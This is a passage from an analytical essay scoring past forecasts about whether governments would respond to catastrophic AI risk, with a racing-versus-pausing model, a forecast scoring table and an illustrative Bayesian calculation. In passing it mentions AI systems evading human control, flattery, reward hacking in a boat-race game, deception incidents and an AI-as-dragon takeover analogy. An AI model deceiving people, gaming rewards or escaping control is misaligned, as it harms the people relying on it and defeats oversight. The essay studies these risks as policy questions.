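Losing control therefore has to look at least 1.6 times as bad as winning looks good. Under the same assumptions, that threshold is about 8.9 if the rival is racing. Between the two thresholds, both states would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

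This quantifies the 2013 disagreement between James Miller and Anna Salamon about whether armies would race to build AI they knew to be dangerous. Miller's dilemma holds when $C$ is low, and Salamon's hope becomes reasonable when $C$ is high. Human extinction would exceed either threshold for almost anybody who believed the 15 percent figure, so whether armies race depends heavily on whether leaders believe it.

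Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly see losing control of AI as costly. They cite the open letters and polls of 2023, then Biden's order, the Bletchley summit, the two institutes and the Seoul network, and conclude that this perceived cost is "a concrete driver of state policy". This is the weakest part of the paper. They wrote in May 2026, but their list of government actions ends in May 2024, so it omits Newsom's veto, the revocation of Biden's order and the Paris summit. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper had not yet gone through peer review.

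Even the actions the paper lists don't quite support the conclusion. A country in its model can only race or pause, but a government that sets up an institute to test AI systems while companies keep building them does neither. The paper leaves this third option, more safety alongside continued development, for future work, though it is roughly what governments chose in 2023. It also lists as a limitation that real countries aren't single players, and that a party trying to hold power through a four-year election cycle may act against the country's long-term interest. That limitation applies to much of what happened in Washington in 2025.

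### The case that the alarm was exaggerated

Some people think governments had little to respond to, and on this view a government that withdraws a bad rule has responded to the evidence. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute four days after the revocation, called Biden's order ill-considered and one-size-fits-all. It argued that the order threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to suit themselves. The libertarian Cato Institute considered some hopes and fears about AI "rooted more in science fiction than fact" and others quite reasonable.

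Barnett and colleagues offer the best general argument for this position, although they didn't write about the order. Engineers made cars and planes safe by building successive versions and fixing what went wrong. Developers made language models much more controllable in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks have precedents in existing systems, such as flattery or the cheating for points seen in OpenAI's boat race. If so, officials can wait for a problem to appear before writing rules about it.

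The criticism of Biden's order doesn't fit the reporting duty very well. That duty applied only above a threshold that no released model had clearly crossed, and it only required companies to report information. Regulatory capture would have been a bigger danger with the licences Altman suggested to the Senate, but Biden did not adopt them.

Calling the retreat a correction also implies that someone reassessed the danger and found it smaller. More than a year before he took office, Trump had promised to cancel the order. He may have been right to, but there is little sign that he reassessed catastrophic risk first. The survival of the American institute and its testing looks more like a considered correction, because officials kept the part that the industry and security agencies found useful.

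The administration's behaviour in 2026 weakens this reading. Trump first cancelled an order that would have set up voluntary reviews of frontier models. According to Lawfare, opponents feared that the reviews would become licensing, and one source called the order "just something doomers wanted". In June he signed a softer version that let companies submit new models within a 30-day window.

Observers disagreed about the order Trump signed. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* describes it as a crushing defeat for opponents of regulation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) found "a small but meaningful shift". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the delay and the softer wording as signs that technology executives could hold up White House policy. Because the scheme is voluntary, all three readings can be true. But if the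 fears of 2023 had been mostly science fiction, Trump would have been an unlikely president to return to pre-release testing after seeing what new models could do.

The White House had also begun asking for a say in model releases, though no law gave it one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House made a request to Anthropic with no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". People who opposed Biden's order because they feared arbitrary government power had reason to dislike this arrangement more than the order.

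### Scoring the forecasts

"Governments would not respond" can mean four different things, and they did not all turn out the same way.

| Claim | Who made it | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments would not notice the danger | Yudkowsky came closest, in 2013 | 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Biden's order mentioned models that evade human control | Wrong |
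| They would not consider the policy that was needed | Yudkowsky, 2013 | Britain funded research on control. Some legislators backed a ban on superintelligence, but no major government backed a worldwide halt | Wrong if the policy was research, mostly right so far if it was a halt |
| What they did would be insufficient | Muehlhauser, Wei Dai, Soares and Yudkowsky | The EU gained power over sales of models, and nobody built an off switch | Right by MIRI's standard, otherwise undecided |
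| Their alarm would fade | None of the pessimists before 2023, but some of Barnett's readers that November | It faded in 2024 and 2025 and returned in 2026 | Right for a while |

Yudkowsky's 2021 comparison with pandemics and mortgage defaults is more precise. Britain has clearly done better on AI than governments did on mortgages, because it has a well-staffed institute looking for the danger in advance. The comparison with pandemics is closer, because Britain's earlier plans did not prepare it well for COVID, and nobody knows how useful the institute would be in an AI emergency.

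The forecast was too pessimistic about diplomacy, since American and Chinese presidents have now discussed AI themselves. It will also have been wrong about a new hotline if the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing works.

Christiano's 2013 forecast did well, though it was easy to meet. Governments grew concerned while AI was still less capable than people at many jobs, and able researchers, including Christiano, moved into relevant work. He also expected governments to think about an economy that hardly needs human workers. Parliamentarians now talk much more about AI and jobs, but this is weaker than what he described.

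Muehlhauser's argument for hope had three steps, and the first two have happened. Visible signals came before human-level AI, as he thought likely, and governments and companies took safety measures. Nobody has tested the last step, that such measures would be enough. Schubert's sleepwalk bias explains 2023 well, because people reacted before anybody had died. By 2025 two of Schubert's exceptions mattered more, as voters ranked other problems higher and governments worried that holding back would help their rivals.

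Barnett's most specific forecast, that the United States would require sensible tests for deception before 2035, is still open. SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents of deception, but not to run the kinds of test he listed. Europe has come closer to requiring such tests, but the forecast covers only the United States.

JWS, one of his readers, was too confident that the trend could not reverse, although AI risk did remain a political issue. The most accurate reader was Harrison Durland, who feared in November 2023 that action would be delayed, watered down or diverted to less existential risks. Britain delayed its bill, California passed a weaker law than the one Newsom vetoed, and the Paris summit turned to jobs and energy. But Durland gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how much a better outcome would have surprised him.

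Another reader gave a 40 percent chance that Biden's order would clearly disappoint respected AI safety people by late 2025. It probably did not. Many people who worry about AI were disappointed that Trump cancelled the order, but that is different from being disappointed with the order itself. The reader had also suggested that the order would not lead to better policy, but California and New York later reused its compute threshold in their own laws.

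A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 40 percent scores $0.4^2 = 0.16$, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. If it did happen, the 40 percent forecast scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The reader's wording allows either interpretation, so the forecast could be judged respectable or poor.

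### What counts as serious

Much of the disagreement about these scores comes from the word "serious". After governments act, forecasters can raise or lower the standard for a serious response to fit what they predicted.

Yudkowsky set his standard for an adequate government response before the surge in attention. In 2021 he said that only an effort comparable to the Second World War would start to buy significant time, and in March 2023, before nearly all the government measures, he called for a worldwide halt. But his 2013 post was vaguer, and a reader of it might well have counted Britain's £27 million fund for research on AI control as the policy he predicted officials would never consider.

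Barnett's standard was loose too. He wrote in 2023 that society would give AI something close to the attention and diligence it deserves, and how much it deserves depends on how hard it is to control advanced AI. One LessWrong reader thought it was hard to claim that the world wasn't taking AI safety seriously when the King was giving prepared remarks on it to 28 countries. In 2026 Lawfare's writer called the voluntary review that Trump cancelled about as mild as a "serious government response" could be. So the threshold for a serious response ranges from a voluntary review to a world war, depending on who is judging.

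MIRI's recent work suggests a more useful test, which is whether governments can find the large clusters of chips and order their owners to stop. People could check this without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. Barnett and Scher, writing in May 2025 with the retreat well under way, expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance, but worried about what kind of involvement it would be. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but can preserve it with relatively little sacrifice if they act soon. At the end of 2026, governments had done little to build the ability to find and shut down their own companies' clusters.

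### How far the reversal should change anyone's mind

A small calculation helps to separate the disagreements. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose there are three possibilities:

- governments are inattentive and mostly ignore the danger;
- they are attentive, but what they do is insufficient and often doesn't last;
- they are responsive and tighten their rules as AI improves.

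Before 2023, a pessimist might have assigned these probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each also has a probability of producing the surge of 2023 and, if a surge occurs, of producing the retreat of 2024 and 2025.

| Governments are | Prior | Chance of the surge | Chance of the retreat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inattentive | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18% |
| attentive but insufficient | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 58% |
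| responsive and tightening | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 23% |

To get the result, multiply across each row and divide by the sum of the three products. For the middle row,

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.5\times 0.6}{0.028+0.090+0.036}\approx 0.58.$$

The surge alone would have put the probabilities of the three rows at about 11, 41 and 49 percent, so someone using these numbers in November 2023 would reasonably have leaned towards Barnett's view. The retreat then moves most of the probability to the middle row.

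The result depends heavily on the 0.2 chance that a responsive government would retreat anyway. If one election caused most of the retreat, it is weaker evidence of how governments usually behave, and 0.5 might be fairer. The three results would then be about 13, 43 and 43 percent. The American reporting duty ended because of the election, but the British delay and the French summit had other causes, so a number between 0.2 and 0.5 seems best. With 0.35, the results are about 15, 50 and 35 percent.

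The first row stays below 20 percent in every version, because inattentive governments would hardly ever have produced the events of 2023, whatever they did afterwards. The revival of 2026 also counts against that row. It does less to distinguish the other two, because a new round of voluntary accords is about what we would expect under either.

These probabilities are easy to choose once the events are known. Treating the retreat as a single event at least avoids counting Trump's election twice, once for the revocation and again for the renamed institute. The categories also overlap more than the table allows. Governments could keep tightening their rules for ten years and still do too little, in which case Barnett and the pessimists would both be right.

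### Why this says little about takeoff speed

The pessimists' forecasts about governments developed alongside a belief in fast takeoff, but if those forecasts prove right, it doesn't follow that takeoff will be fast. Governments would probably respond poorly to a fast takeoff because they would have little time, but they also respond poorly to things that happen slowly.

The reversals of 2024 and 2025 happened while AI was progressing gradually and visibly. Companies released a stronger model every few months and published the test results. By 2025 ordinary programmers could watch an AI agent do software tasks that would have taken them hours. Newsom, Trump and the organisers of the Paris summit all had more evidence of what AI could do than governments had at Bletchley. They pulled back for political and economic reasons that would have applied whether the last stage of AI development was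 going to take three months or ten years.

In the terms of the calculation above, the chance of seeing this retreat is about the same under a fast takeoff as under a slow one:

$$\frac{P(\text{retreat}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{retreat}\mid\text{slow})}\approx 1.$$

A likelihood ratio of one does not change the odds. Learning about takeoff speed requires studying how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far chips and slow experiments hold it back.

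The record weakens one argument for being relaxed about a slow takeoff, which is that governments with years of visible warning would steadily prepare. They had several years, and some prepared and then stopped. The record also weakens Yudkowsky's original reason for pessimism about governments, that there would be almost no time for politics, since there was time for four summits, a change of American president and a reversal of policy.

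Yudkowsky and Soares don't think slow progress would save us. They compare AI to dragons that somebody is raising as slaves, and say the speed of the dragons' growth hardly matters because they will roast their owner once grown. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slow growth would make a dragon safer, since dragons don't exist. They prefer to compare future AI with Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but couldn't take over the world. They argue that if AI stays at that level of power for years, people can find and correct problems.

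Takeoff speed matters in judging whether the existing laws are sufficient. Dario Amodei thinks transparency laws such as SB 53 are the right place to start, because they will provide evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that this looks "dangerously naive" given Amodei's own estimate that powerful AI is one or two years away. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the duties in its successor began almost two years later, in January 2026. Even if legislators had started on a second law that day, it would take effect around the end of 2027 if it took equally long. That would be soon enough if AI develops gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expect, but it could easily be too late on Amodei's estimate.
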